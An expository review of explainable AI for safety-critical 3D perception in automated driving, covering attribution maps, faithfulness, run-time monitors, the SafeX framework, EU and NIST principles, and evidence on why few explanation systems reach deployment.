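# Explainable AI in safety-critical 3D perception: why frameworks rarely become working systems

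## What 3D perception systems do and what it means to explain them

3D perception uses camera, LiDAR or radar data to estimate which objects surround a machine, where they are and which way they face. A LiDAR sensor measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. Automated cars, trains, aircraft and mobile robots all use some form of 3D perception. In a car, perception passes a list of objects to planning, which chooses a path, and control then steers and brakes to follow that path, so the car cannot plan around an object that perception misses.

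Deep neural networks now do most of this work because they outperform older methods. They are also opaque, because a network turns sensor data into a list of objects through millions of learned numbers that don't show people why it produced that list. Explainable AI (XAI) covers methods that try to show why. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar et al., 2024) reviews 84 publications on such methods and concludes that XAI is essential to safe and trustworthy driving systems but not sufficient on its own.

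### One frame, one pedestrian

Suppose a pedestrian stands at the kerb 25 metres ahead of a car, half turned towards the road, in view of the car's roof LiDAR and front camera. The camera captures edges and colour, which help identify an object, but a flat image is a poor guide to distance. LiDAR measures position accurately but gives much less information about what the object is. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), the driving dataset behind many of the experiments in this field, used a LiDAR that turned 20 times a second and returned up to 1.4 million points a second. That makes at most 70,000 points per turn, spread over everything around the car, so one person at 25 metres gets a very small share.

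A detector has to combine the two records. *Cross Modal Transformer* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this with a transformer, a network that mixes information among tokens, which are lists of numbers that each represent a small part of the input. Two separate networks first condense the raw data. One sorts the LiDAR points into a bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid of cells around the car and turns each cell into a token. The other turns patches of the camera images into tokens. *Towards Trustworthy and Explainable AI for Perception Models* (Beemelmanns, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026), which builds on this detector, reports 180 by 180 LiDAR cells and six camera maps of 40 by 100 patches, or 56,400 tokens in all. If the grid spans about 100 metres, each cell is a little over half a metre wide. The pedestrian fills one or two cells, plus a few image patches.

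Next, the network encodes the position of each token. A LiDAR cell already has a known position, but an image patch doesn't, because a pixel gives a direction without a distance. The network therefore samples points at a series of depths along the patch's line of sight and adds an encoding of all of them to the patch. It can then use the position encodings to match the pedestrian's LiDAR cell with the pedestrian's image patches.

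Next, the model uses object queries, which are candidate objects that each start from a point in 3D space and collect information from the tokens over several layers. Attention weights determine how much a query takes from each token, and researchers often display these weights as an explanation. Finally, one small sub-network converts each query into class scores and another converts it into a box. For the pedestrian, the output might be the class "pedestrian" with a confidence of 0.82 and a box centred 24.8 metres ahead and 3.1 metres to the right, 0.7 metres long, 0.6 wide and 1.7 high, with a heading 70 degrees to the left of the car's. The system discards candidates below a confidence threshold.

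Other detectors produce the same kind of box differently. BEVFusion, which Yan and colleagues use as a comparison, projects the camera features onto the top-down grid and combines them there with the LiDAR features. Each cell of the joint grid mixes data from both sensors, so an explanation that highlights a cell doesn't show which sensor supplied the evidence.

### Which "why"?

Explaining why the system detected the pedestrian means answering at least four questions: why there is an object there rather than empty pavement, why it is a pedestrian rather than a cyclist, why it is at 24.8 metres rather than 27, and why it is facing the road. The evidence need not be the same for each. For example, the image may determine the class while a dozen laser points determine the distance.

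*OccAM's Laser* (Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the split. Its method produces an attribution map (also known as a saliency map), which scores each LiDAR point by how much it mattered to one particular detection. The method deletes random portions of the point cloud, runs the detector again and compares the result with the original detection, using separate terms for class, confidence, position, size and heading. Multiplying these terms gives one blended map, in which a point that only helped with the heading can appear beside a point that was essential to detecting the object at all. Using a single term gives a map for that property alone. For image-based detectors, *DExT* (2022) likewise produces one map for the class decision and another for each coordinate of the box. A heat map over a pedestrian is hard to use if it doesn't indicate which property it explains.

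### The pedestrian who is not on the list

All of this assumes that the network detects the object. If it misses the pedestrian, there is no box, class or confidence score to explain. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) calls such failures silent because the planner gets no sign that anything is wrong.

Detectors often miss objects. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran one camera-only and one LiDAR-only detector over the nuScenes validation scenes. Both detectors found 28.4% of the pedestrians, the camera detector alone found 13.7%, the LiDAR detector alone found 20.8%, and neither found the remaining 37.1%. Across all object types, the share of objects missed by both detectors rose with distance, from 5.2% within 10 metres to 58.3% beyond 50 metres.

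The 37.1% probably overstates the problem. A person counted as found only if a predicted box overlapped the true one by a set amount when viewed from above. Caesar and colleagues had rejected overlap as a criterion because a pedestrian is so small that a slight error in position leaves no overlap at all. Some of the "missed" people were likely detected slightly out of position. Yatbaz and colleagues used a more forgiving criterion, accepting any prediction of the right type within 3 metres, and looked only at a corridor 50 metres long in front of the car. They still found at least one missed road user in 15% of the test frames. Misses can also go uncounted because of how a dataset is labelled. *STCrowd* (2022), a dataset of crowded scenes, leaves out pedestrians with fewer than 15 LiDAR points, so overlooking them doesn't lower a detector's score.

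A missed object can sometimes be explained by examining a rejected candidate that survives inside the network. *DExT* includes a motorcycle that the detector had scored at 0.13 against a threshold of 0.5, and the saliency map shows that the fuel tank and throttle contributed to that score. The detector had picked up evidence of the motorcycle, but too weakly to report it. Where no candidate is left, *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) proposes supplying the true box by hand and computing which parts of the image would have supported it. A blank map then suggests that the network never learned the relevant features. This method works on a labelled dataset but not in a moving car, where nobody has the true box.

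A map of the input also doesn't show which part of the detector failed. In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) traced misses in two image detectors to five internal causes: no candidate region covered the object, the box-adjusting step moved a good box off it, the classifier assigned the wrong class, the classifier mistook the object for background, or the detector discarded a correct box as a duplicate of a worse-placed but more confident one. Most errors that looked like bad localisation from the outside came from the classifier. The transformer of Yan and colleagues doesn't remove duplicates, so the last cause has no direct counterpart there, but the others presumably do.

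Sometimes a detector misses an object because it has too little data, and a heat map adds little to that explanation. *3DPillars* (2025) reports that its LiDAR detector missed a distant pedestrian and a distant cyclist because so few points came back from them.

### Kinds of explanation

Post-hoc methods explain models that were not built to be interpretable. *OccAM's Laser* and *DExT* are both post-hoc methods that probe a finished detector and draw a map. A model is interpretable by design when people can follow its intermediate steps from input to output, as with a traffic-sign classifier that first extracts colour and shape and then applies a rule to them. Kuznietsov and colleagues consider such models generally more trustworthy but say that building them takes a lot of expert knowledge.

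Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) also warn, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, that a claim that a model is "interpretable by design" needs the same testing as any other explanation. The warning applies well beyond language models. Their example is attention, whose weights researchers had treated as inherently readable until later experiments cast doubt on whether they reflect what drives the output.

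Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as the box around a particular pedestrian, while a global explanation describes the model as a whole. Kuznietsov and colleagues place cohort explanations between the two. Schinagl and colleagues provide a good example. They scaled and aligned the boxes of every pedestrian, averaged the maps, and found that the outline of the head and shoulders mattered most. This is useful for understanding how the detector recognises pedestrians in general, but it does not explain the output for a particular pedestrian.

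### Plausible is not faithful

Plausibility is how right an explanation looks to a person, and faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on distinguishing the two because an explanation can have either without the other.

In the pedestrian example, a display in the car colours the LiDAR points on the body by importance, and the head and shoulders appear red. An engineer is satisfied, because people recognise each other that way. But if the network relied mainly on the gap in the ground points behind the pedestrian, where the body blocks the laser, the display would miss this because it colours only points on the body. The head and shoulders may well be the most important points on the body, but the display would still mislead the engineer about why the network placed the box there.

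The supposition is plausible. Schinagl and colleagues found that PointPillars, a widely used LiDAR detector, reported objects inside boxes that contained no points, and their maps traced these detections to distinctive cut-outs in the ground. They also found that deleting every point inside a detected box did not reduce confidence to zero. If the detection at the kerb depends on such a cut-out, it may fail on a surface that returns few laser points anyway, even if the body stands out clearly. The engineer who approved the map with the red head and shoulders would have no reason to test for that failure.

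Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot judge by eye whether an explanation is faithful to the model, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Faithfulness has to be tested on the model itself, by deleting the body points and seeing whether the box stays. A cruder check is to scramble the network's learned weights and see whether the explanation changes. If it does not, the explanation method explains nothing about the model, according to a 2018 result by Adebayo and colleagues that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) restates.

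Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, because it encourages people to rely on it without justification. A faithful explanation that looks odd is often valuable. When PointPillars misclassified a dumpster as a car, the map highlighted the dumpster's top rear edge, which the detector had apparently treated as a roof rail. That explanation looks odd, but it gives a developer something to fix. Plausibility and faithfulness are both matters of degree, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be strictly faithful, so in practice an explanation should be faithful enough for its stated use.

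### Two neighbours of explanation

Discussions of trustworthy perception usually cover two further properties that are not explanations. One is calibration, which means that the confidence or error range a model outputs matches how often it is right. If a calibrated detector gives a thousand pedestrian detections a score of 0.8, about 800 of them should be real. *3DPillars* suggests that overconfidence, a failure of calibration, may cause some of its false alarms.

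Calibrated confidence scores help a planner decide how far to rely on a box, but they don't explain why the box is there. They also cover only the boxes the detector produces, not the objects it misses. Yatbaz and colleagues tried using low confidence as an alarm for missed objects, and it did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.436 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Their explanation is that frames with misses tend to be crowded, and crowded frames also contain more high-scoring detections. Their own run-time monitor, which checks the detector while it operates, uses the network's internal activity over several frames and reached 0.704. But when set to catch 95% of the bad frames, it also raised the alarm on 76% of the good ones.

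Robustness is stable performance when the input gets worse. Yan and colleagues tested it by switching off the LiDAR and measuring mean average precision, a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1. Their detector fell from 0.691 with both sensors to zero with only the cameras. After training that randomly withheld one sensor or the other, it scored 0.703 with both and 0.383 with only the cameras. The test showed that the first version could not work without LiDAR, and it did not require an attribution map.

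### Who would use an explanation, and where

To find a bug, the developer needs a faithful map for each property of the pedestrian's box, however long it takes to compute and however ugly the result. A safety assessor needs evidence over many pedestrians that the detector relies on sensible cues. That evidence goes into a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The operator, whether a test driver or a remote supervisor, has seconds at most to decide whether to step in. A passenger wants to know why the car just braked and whether that is normal, and the explanation should lead to trust that matches what the car can do. The temptation to settle for plausibility is strongest here, because the passenger cannot check. The accident investigator arrives afterwards, quite possibly because of a missed detection, and needs recorded sensor data and the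 exact version of the network to establish what failed and who is liable. Unlike the car, the investigator can supply a true box, because by then somebody knows where the pedestrian stood.

The explanations these people can get depend on which of three stages the explanation runs in. In an offline experiment, researchers work without a time limit on a recorded dataset whose true boxes are known. In a prototype, the system runs on live data in a real vehicle, normally with trained staff on board. In a series product, it runs in vehicles that customers own or ride in. Strictly speaking, an explanation is deployed only when a system produces it outside the laboratory and delivers it to a person or another component.

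The first two stages differ greatly in how quickly an explanation is needed. Schinagl and colleagues' method runs the detector 3,000 times to explain one LiDAR scan, which took 50 seconds on a desktop graphics card. The LiDAR in nuScenes delivers a new scan every 50 milliseconds. A developer can wait 50 seconds, but an operator in a moving car would get the explanation after a thousand more scans had arrived.

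There are many proposals for what ought to happen, including SafeX, the conceptual framework at the end of Kuznietsov and colleagues' review, but few running systems. Beemelmanns and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that concrete implementations for 3D scene understanding "remain scarce" and that most research stays offline. Their own module, from Aachen, reached a prototype vehicle. Why have so few others reached that stage when so many people agree on the principles?

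## What the frameworks ask for

Kuznietsov and colleagues found no published requirements written specifically for AI in automated driving, so they started from two general lists, one European and one American. Those lists give an engineer very little guidance on building a pedestrian detector. SafeX, the framework at the end of their review, adds a helpful architecture but leaves open most of the decisions needed to turn it into a working system.

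### Two lists of principles

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) set seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. Under transparency, the group wants developers to explain decisions "in a manner adapted to the stakeholder concerned" and to tell people what the system can and cannot do. Safety includes a fallback plan. In July 2020 the group turned the requirements into a self-assessment checklist for developers.

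The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Adoption is voluntary, according to a summary by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, *New NIST AI framework offers guidance on risk management and governance*. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the framework, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The system should be safe, valid and reliable, "accountable and transparent", and "explainable and interpretable". It should also withstand attacks and recover from failures, protect privacy, and keep harmful bias under control. Validity and reliability are the basis for the other characteristics, and accountability and transparency relate to all of them.

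In NIST's terms, transparency is also distinct from explainability and interpretability. Transparency is about what happened, explainability is about how the system reached its decision, and interpretability is about why, including what the decision means to the user. For the pedestrian at the kerb, "what" is the box on the object list, "how" is the processing that turned camera and LiDAR tokens into that box, and "why" might be that the car has detected a person who could step into its path.

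Kuznietsov and colleagues use the same words differently. They call a system interpretable only if it is simple enough for a reasonably experienced user to follow the causal process from input to output. They call it explainable if it adds an explanation to its output, even one that misrepresents how the output was produced. NIST says that describing why a system made a prediction can often address risks to interpretability. A black-box detector with a good description attached could therefore count as interpretable under NIST's wording but not under Kuznietsov and colleagues' definition. A contract that requires an "interpretable" detector should specify which meaning applies.

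The review sorts both lists by whether a requirement concerns the data, the model or human agency:

| Source of the requirement | EU guidelines | NIST framework | Transferable to driving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Privacy and data governance; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Privacy-enhanced; fair, with harmful bias managed | Yes |
| Model | Technical robustness and safety; transparency; accountability; societal and environmental well-being | Safe; accountable and transparent; valid and reliable; secure and resilient; explainable and interpretable | Yes |
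| Agency | Human agency and oversight | No matching characteristic | Depends on the level of automation |

The data row matters for perception because cameras record faces and number plates, and training data can underrepresent some people. Kuznietsov and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues, who found that detectors were more likely to miss pedestrians who were children or had darker skin. Explanations could serve as evidence here, for instance by showing that a detector works without personally identifying features, but the less faithful an explanation is to the detector, the weaker that evidence is.

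Human agency is harder to transfer. A car at level 3 of the usual automation scale still has a driver who must be ready to take over. At levels 4 and 5 no one has to be ready, so there may be no one to oversee the car. The review's answer is that explanations can at least bring passengers' trust into line with what the car can do, which is useful but much less than oversight.

Neither list contains a number. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment and warns that requirements, such as predictive accuracy and interpretability, can conflict with each other. Two teams could build quite different pedestrian detectors and both claim to follow the lists.

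### Five uses for an explanation

To get closer to engineering, Kuznietsov and colleagues sorted the published methods by what the explanation is for. They arrived at five uses.

In an interpretable design, the algorithm's construction shows the causal relationship between input and output. An interpretable surrogate model is a readable model that approximates a black box. For example, Ponn and colleagues trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees) to predict a camera detector's score from information about the surroundings, then calculated how much each condition contributed. Because the forest's inputs are conditions such as rain rather than pixels, it can help explain when the detector does badly but not which part of a pedestrian the detector used.

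In interpretable monitoring, a readable model checks another model's output to make the car safer. Hacker and Seewig built a traffic sign monitor that includes such a check. It computes a saliency map for the sign in view and measures how far that map is from a stored map for the same type of sign. If the network reports a stop sign but relies on different image features than it usually does for stop signs, the result may be wrong.

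Auxiliary explanations are extra information the algorithm produces when it runs, mostly heat maps and attention weights. Interpretable safety validation uses a readable algorithm to generate dangerous behaviour by other road users, so engineers can test the car against it before release.

Some methods don't fit the auxiliary category well. The review lists low overhead as one of the category's advantages, since the explanation is a by-product, but it includes *OccAM's Laser*, which runs the detector 3,000 times to explain one LiDAR scan. Anyone choosing methods from the review's summary table would badly underestimate how much computation *OccAM's Laser* needs.

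### How SafeX works

SafeX puts an "explainable monitoring system" between the vehicle and its users. Perception, planning and control do their normal jobs and also supply explanatory information, which can come from a surrogate, an auxiliary explanation, or the module itself if it is interpretable by design. The monitoring system checks each module's output and sends back safety feedback. It also answers users' questions with information from the modules. If a monitor reports behaviour that it cannot verify, an interpretable function may take over as a fallback. The design does not include safety validation, presumably because that happens before the car goes on the road.

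The paper describes two variants. In the first, all three modules are black boxes. Suppose the detector reports the pedestrian 24.8 metres ahead. A heat map marks the camera pixels that influenced this result. Ponn and colleagues' random forest uses the surrounding conditions to identify likely perception errors. The monitor then checks whether the detector really found a pedestrian. It is a concept bottleneck model by Keser and colleagues, a network that has to recognise human-readable features before it produces its output.

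These parts come from different experiments and don't fit a detector that combines cameras with LiDAR. A map of camera pixels leaves out the LiDAR points. Ponn and colleagues studied camera-based detection, and Keser and colleagues designed their monitor for flat boxes in images. A flat box has no depth, so the monitor might confirm that the region contains a person without checking whether that person is 24.8 metres away or 27. For planning, an estimate of 27 metres could be the more dangerous mistake. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the monitor has no prediction to verify. The random forest may help a little by flagging conditions in which misses are common.

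Kuznietsov and colleagues describe explanation for LiDAR and for sensor fusion as highly unexplored, and their first recommendation is more work on both.

Later in the pipeline, the black-box planner is paired with a heat map of possible goals, a model that explains manoeuvres by simulating alternatives, and a decision tree that checks the planner's decisions. Schmidt and colleagues proposed the tree and evaluated it only on lane changes. A clustering method helps engineers interpret the controller's signals.

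The second variant replaces the black boxes with modules that are interpretable by design. The proposed perception module is a network by Losch and colleagues, who tied each of its internal channels to a visual concept that people can recognise. The planner searches a small tree of manoeuvres such as lane changes, and an engineer can read the tree. The controller is still a neural network, but an interpretable step projects its output onto a set of safe actions.

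This is tidier, but the perception part is again not 3D. Losch and colleagues' network does semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. It labels the pedestrian's pixels "person" but produces no distance, size or heading. Another component would have to turn the labelled pixels into boxes for the planner, and that component would need explaining too. The variant is also conditional on the interpretable functions meeting "the performance requirements", but none are given.

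### The earlier frameworks

Kuznietsov and colleagues found three earlier frameworks and judged them too general. For one of them this seems a bit harsh.

*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) places an "explainer" between the user and the driving modules. The explainer takes data from perception, planning and control, and from the event data recorder, the car's equivalent of a flight recorder. An accident investigator can request a log of all explanations for a given period, while other users ask one question at a time.

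Omeiza and colleagues also set out what an explanation of perception should contain, using the example of a pedestrian called Molly. It should include which sensors recorded her, how the software transformed the data, and where and when this happened. It should also include how the system classified her and her actions, which algorithm detected and tracked her, and with what confidence. They want "authorised entities" to have real-time access to all of this, on board or remotely. SafeX is less concrete about what an explanation should contain.

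Omeiza and colleagues don't include a check on the modules. Their explainer reports but doesn't intervene. If the detector missed Molly, the log would show that she was missing from the car's model of its surroundings, which could help an investigator but wouldn't protect her. They also admit that existing explanations offer little assurance of faithfulness. In much of the work they reviewed, people watched driving videos and wrote down plausible reasons for the car's behaviour, and researchers then trained networks to imitate those reasons.

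The other two frameworks take different approaches. According to the review, Atakishiyev and colleagues (2021) designed theirs for end-to-end driving, in which a single network replaces the separate modules. An explanation component explains each driving action, and simulation and road tests use those explanations to confirm that the car complies with regulations. Kuznietsov and colleagues object that the framework doesn't show how particular explanation techniques would fit in. Brajovic and colleagues (2023) cover the whole development cycle in four steps: defining the use case, collecting data, developing the model and operating it, with monitoring in proportion to the risk. Theirs is the only framework that starts before a model exists, but it isn't specific to vehicles and doesn't make provision for users' questions.

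### The case for modules

Kuznietsov and colleagues chose a modular concept, although much research goes into end-to-end driving. They argue that errors are easier to trace when perception and planning are separate. Researchers can also improve one component without redesigning the rest, and developers can choose explanation methods to suit their regulators, their users and the degree of safety they want. Above all, several methods together may catch a fault that any one of them would miss. They call this a "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which every method has gaps but the gaps shouldn't line up.

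The point about tracing errors seems right, because if the car brakes unnecessarily, it helps to know whether perception detected an obstacle that wasn't there or planning responded wrongly to a real one. The Swiss cheese argument depends on the layers failing independently, and in the black-box variant they might not. The heat map and the surrogate both describe the same detector. The monitor is a separate network, but if it uses the same camera as the detector, low sun could impair both at once. A monitor that used LiDAR to check a camera detector would be a better second layer. SafeX permits this but doesn't require it.

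Swapping components raises a different problem, because it only works if the connections between them stay fixed.

### SafeX as a specification

The SafeX paper calls its framework conceptual, so it would be unfair to expect a technical standard. But it also describes the framework as designed to be "readily used", so it is reasonable to ask what a team would learn from it. The team would learn which components to build, which way information flows, and one option for what happens when a monitor flags a problem, but would still lack a time limit, a test for faithfulness and a clear idea of who the explanations are for.

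SafeX doesn't specify the format of the explanations that modules send up to the monitoring system, or of the safety feedback that the monitoring system sends back down. In the black-box variant, the detector's box is in metres relative to the car, while the heat map and the monitor use image pixels. An implementer has to decide how to match them, and whether a heat map explains the pedestrian's class, position or heading. "Safety feedback" could mean a warning light, a probability, or an instruction to ignore the box.

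SafeX also sets no time limits, although the review warns that a monitor must not take too long or use up the main system's resources. It would probably need at least two, because a monitor that checks every scan from the nuScenes LiDAR has 50 milliseconds before the next one arrives, while a passenger who asks why the car braked can wait a second or two for an answer.

On faithfulness, the review warns that attention maps, saliency maps and Shapley values (which divide the credit for an output among the inputs) are inconsistent and not necessarily correct, and it calls for rigorous testing that focuses on failures. Yet the black-box variant includes a heat map but no test that the map must pass before the car shows it to someone.

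The system also needs a rule for what the car does when a monitor disagrees with the detector. Suppose the detector reports a pedestrian and the monitor finds nothing that looks like one. If the car trusts the monitor and ignores the detection, it may hit someone. If it trusts the detector, it may brake hard for a shadow, and the monitor will have made no difference. The car can't assume the monitor is right, because a monitor may itself be too simple or biased, as the review notes. False alarms make this worse. At a cautious setting, Yatbaz and colleagues' run-time monitor raised so many that a car braking at every one would hardly move.

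An interpretable fallback that detects pedestrians as well as the black box does could have been used from the start. If the fallback is worse, handing over to it leaves the car with a weaker detector when the scene is hardest. That detector may still be good enough for slowing down and pulling over. Limiting the fallback to those manoeuvres would be sensible, but SafeX has no such rule.

Finally, the monitoring system's output is meant for "users". The review leaves it to earlier surveys to identify who needs explanations, and it didn't search for work on generating explanations in natural language, though it came across a few examples. So the half of SafeX for communicating with people has much less research behind it than the half for checking modules.

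### More specific proposals since

Some newer work covers single parts of such a design in more detail. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) concentrates on the monitor, learning fuzzy rules from records of how a perception component behaved. Fuzzy rules use graded terms such as "far" or "dark" instead of sharp cut-offs, so people can read them. The rules predict when perception will be unreliable and so define the conditions in which the component is suitable for use. The paper includes a driving case study and a safety case for one example function, so the explanation has a specific reader, the safety assessor.

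*Trustworthy AI for Safety-Critical Perception and Decision Systems*, a 2026 overview by Kshirsagar, proposes that the system act when it is confident and that a human expert decide when uncertainty passes a threshold calibrated for the field of use. This is clearer than SafeX about what happens next, but in a driverless car the expert may be remote and may have only seconds. The rule also relies on the system's confidence, which gives no useful warning of a missed pedestrian. Kshirsagar concedes that the research community "lacks consensus on operationalising these requirements into deployable engineering practice".

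Some recent proposals are still general. *A Multi-Layered Research Framework for Human-Centered AI* (2025) argues for building explanation directly into a vehicle's perception and decision-making, with explanations that adapt to engineers, regulators and passengers. This goal is reasonable, but it is close to the one SafeX started with.

There has been more progress on who gets an explanation and in what form. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) divides the problem into what to deliver, when, to whom and how, and its channels range from speech to vibration and braille. In technical specification TS 6254, ISO/IEC (2025) set out explainability objectives for each type of stakeholder and guidance for each stage of a system's life. A SafeX developer could use both to specify the readers that SafeX leaves out.

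Working versions of the question-answering part are at an early stage. *What's Happening* (2025) describes an interpreter, built in the driving simulator AirSim, that answers passengers through a bird's-eye view, maps, text and voice. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025), participants watched 30-second driving videos and typed questions to what they believed was the car, but a member of the study team typed the answers from prepared notes on each scene.

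## How few systems have been built, and how this is known

Beemelmanns and colleagues wrote that concrete implementations for 3D scene understanding are scarce, in a paper that presented their own. Researchers often describe earlier work as scarce when introducing their own, so the claim needs stronger support. No direct count of running systems seems to exist, so the evidence is indirect and comes from literature reviews, a survey of people who use explanation methods, and the public records of a few projects.

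### What the reviews counted

Kuznietsov and colleagues searched three databases in September 2023 and kept papers that proposed something concrete and gave safety or trust as a reason. Their summary tables list 22 methods for perception, only two of which explain 3D object detectors. One is *OccAM's Laser*, the only method of the 22 that the review describes as working on LiDAR data. The other, by Wang and colleagues, looks for the causes of failed detections, and SafeX uses it for cameras. Most of the other 20 deal with 2D images, for example of traffic signs, traffic lights or sun glare. None of the descriptions mentions a detector that fuses camera and LiDAR data, although the review says that most leading perception systems include LiDAR.

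None of the 22 perception methods has a user study. The tables list seven user studies, all on planning or end-to-end driving. They list none for auxiliary explanations, the category that contains most of the heat maps. The review's text does report one human evaluation in that category, by Zhang and colleagues, but their system was also end-to-end.

The tables also list how researchers evaluated each method. For perception, every entry is a dataset or a simulation, so all 22 methods belong to the offline stage.

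The count is incomplete. The search required words such as "safe" or "trust", together with a driving term, in the title, abstract or keywords, so it could easily have missed a paper on explaining LiDAR networks written for a general computer vision audience. The search is also three years old.

Later reviews use different criteria, so they can't show exactly how much has changed. In *Exploring the Unseen*, Yeong, Panduru and Walsh (2025) review sensor fusion and explainability together, one of the combinations that Kuznietsov and colleagues found missing. They report significant progress in fusion but still call the lack of transparency a primary challenge. They also stress the trade-off between explaining a decision and making it in real time.

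New methods for point clouds are still appearing. *InfoCons* (2025) presents an attribution method for networks that classify point clouds and suggests that it could help people find the root cause of accidents involving LiDAR-based vehicles. Classification is easier than detection, though, because the network doesn't first have to find the object in a street scene.

Some claims that little work exists are careless. In 2022, *OccAM's Laser* used perturbed inputs to explain LiDAR detectors. In 2025, *Explainable LiDAR 3D Point Cloud Segmentation and Clustering*, which uses LiDAR to detect the turbulence that aircraft leave behind, said that explanations based on perturbing the input "remain unexplored" for models that analyse 3D point clouds. It also described explainability for point clouds as "a frontier with limited exploration". The field is small, but researchers also miss each other's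 work, so their introductions can make it look smaller than it is.

Outside perception, explanation methods are much more common. *The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle* (2026) maps 219 peer-reviewed papers onto the stages of building and running a machine learning system. It finds that explainability is widely applied but fragmented, and that researchers haven't sufficiently validated its reliability. Most of the papers concern the deployment phase, but "deployment" here means the phase a method is intended for, so the method may never have been used outside a laboratory.

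Research on the people who receive explanations is largely a separate literature. *Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles* reviews 59 articles published up to April 2024 on what to tell users, when and how. Kuznietsov and colleagues also noticed this split between work on what end users need and work on explaining the driving software.

### A language model reads 617 papers

The broadest count covers explainable AI in general. In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should spend less effort on new explanation methods and more on what explanations are for. To support this, they analysed papers from ICML and two other leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR.

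Abstracts were first searched for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability". A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then kept only the papers it classified as mainly about explaining machine learning models, which left 617. The same model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. The stated period is 2023–2024, although the results table also has a column for ICLR 2025.

According to these answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution, while only 11% formally defined explainability or interpretability. About 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and 11% claimed to have run a user study. The pattern is similar to the one in driving, with many methods and very few checks on whether anyone can use them.

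The questions were about what papers claim, so a paper with a poor faithfulness test counts the same as one with a good test. The share of papers with convincing evidence is presumably below 56%.

The labels are also uncertain. A hand check of 25 paper-question pairs, little more than one per question, agreed with the model on 22 of them (88%). A sample that small is compatible with true agreement anywhere from about 70% to 96%.

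Errors matter most for the low percentages. If the model wrongly answered "yes" for 12% of papers, it would report user studies in 12% of them even if there were none. Its error rate was probably lower on such a simple question, and the share with user studies was steady across conferences, between 9% and 11%. The share with formal definitions varied more, from 7% to 16%. Errors are much less likely to account for the 77%.

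The totals also describe a broader field than the one being criticized. The criticism is aimed at post-hoc methods, but the model classed only a quarter of the papers as mainly post-hoc and half as mainly about models that are interpretable by construction.

Nothing in this count is specific to 3D perception. The closest evidence is a check of 79 papers from CVPR 2025, a computer vision conference. None contained a formal definition, and 19% had user studies, which is better than in the main sample but still low. The count excludes conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are reportedly more common. It also excludes robotics and automotive engineering, where a working prototype might well appear first.

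### What 34 users of these methods reported

Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. They received 43 responses and based their main results on 34, excluding the nine from people who had used only interpretable models.

Two problems came up most often. Fifteen of the 34 (44.1%) didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same number had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. Thirteen (38.2%) struggled to fit the method into their existing workflow or system, and ten (29.4%) lacked the computing resources or data.

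Yet 15 people (44.1%) said explanations had helped significantly, and another 11 (32.4%) said moderately. It is unclear how explanations could help so many people when so many don't know how to check them.

Some of the reported help may come from explanations that only looked right. The most common check on correctness, used by 44.1%, was comparison with expert knowledge, which mainly tests plausibility. Only 35.3% used a quantitative metric, and 23.5% hadn't evaluated correctness at all.

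The positive answers should not be dismissed altogether, though. Even an unfaithful map can lead an engineer to look at a badly labelled image, and the engineer will notice the label whatever the detector was doing. But the paper acknowledges that people who like explanation methods may have been more willing to answer. It also cites earlier research by Kaur and colleagues, which found that some practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

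Respondents seem to have chosen methods rather haphazardly. Feature attribution, the family that includes attribution maps, was the most popular, but its 24 users named 16 different techniques. Just over half of all respondents chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and only 29.4% cited rigorous research behind it.

Because the survey had only 34 respondents, the 44.1% could easily be 30% or 60% in a larger group. About 71% of the respondents were academics, and only six worked in industry. The survey doesn't report how many, if any, worked on vehicles, so it provides evidence about researchers who use explanation methods but little evidence about the people who build cars.

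### The diagnosis, and three objections to it

Moshkovitz and colleagues think results in the field don't accumulate because researchers built methods before settling what an explanation should achieve and how to recognise a good one. They describe gaps in four areas: definitions, the properties explanations must have, evaluation, and the link from an explanation to an action.

All four apply to a heat map over the pedestrian at the kerb. Its makers may not have defined whether it explains the class or the position. They may not have specified how faithful it must be, or whether it must show all the evidence or only the strongest part. They may have scored it with a metric without checking whether it helps an engineer spot a fault. If it does reveal a fault, someone has to be able to act on it. An engineer could add training data, but a passenger couldn't do anything with it.

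In the paper's example of an incomplete explanation, a saliency map may correctly highlight a lesion that the radiologist has already found, without helping to decide what to do about it.

The paper responds to three objections. One is that explainability is too immature for foundations, because many current methods are broken and researchers should discard them and try others. The paper's reply is that foundations can be goals and tests for future methods, and needn't be theorems about existing ones. This seems right, since without a test it is hard to know which methods to discard.

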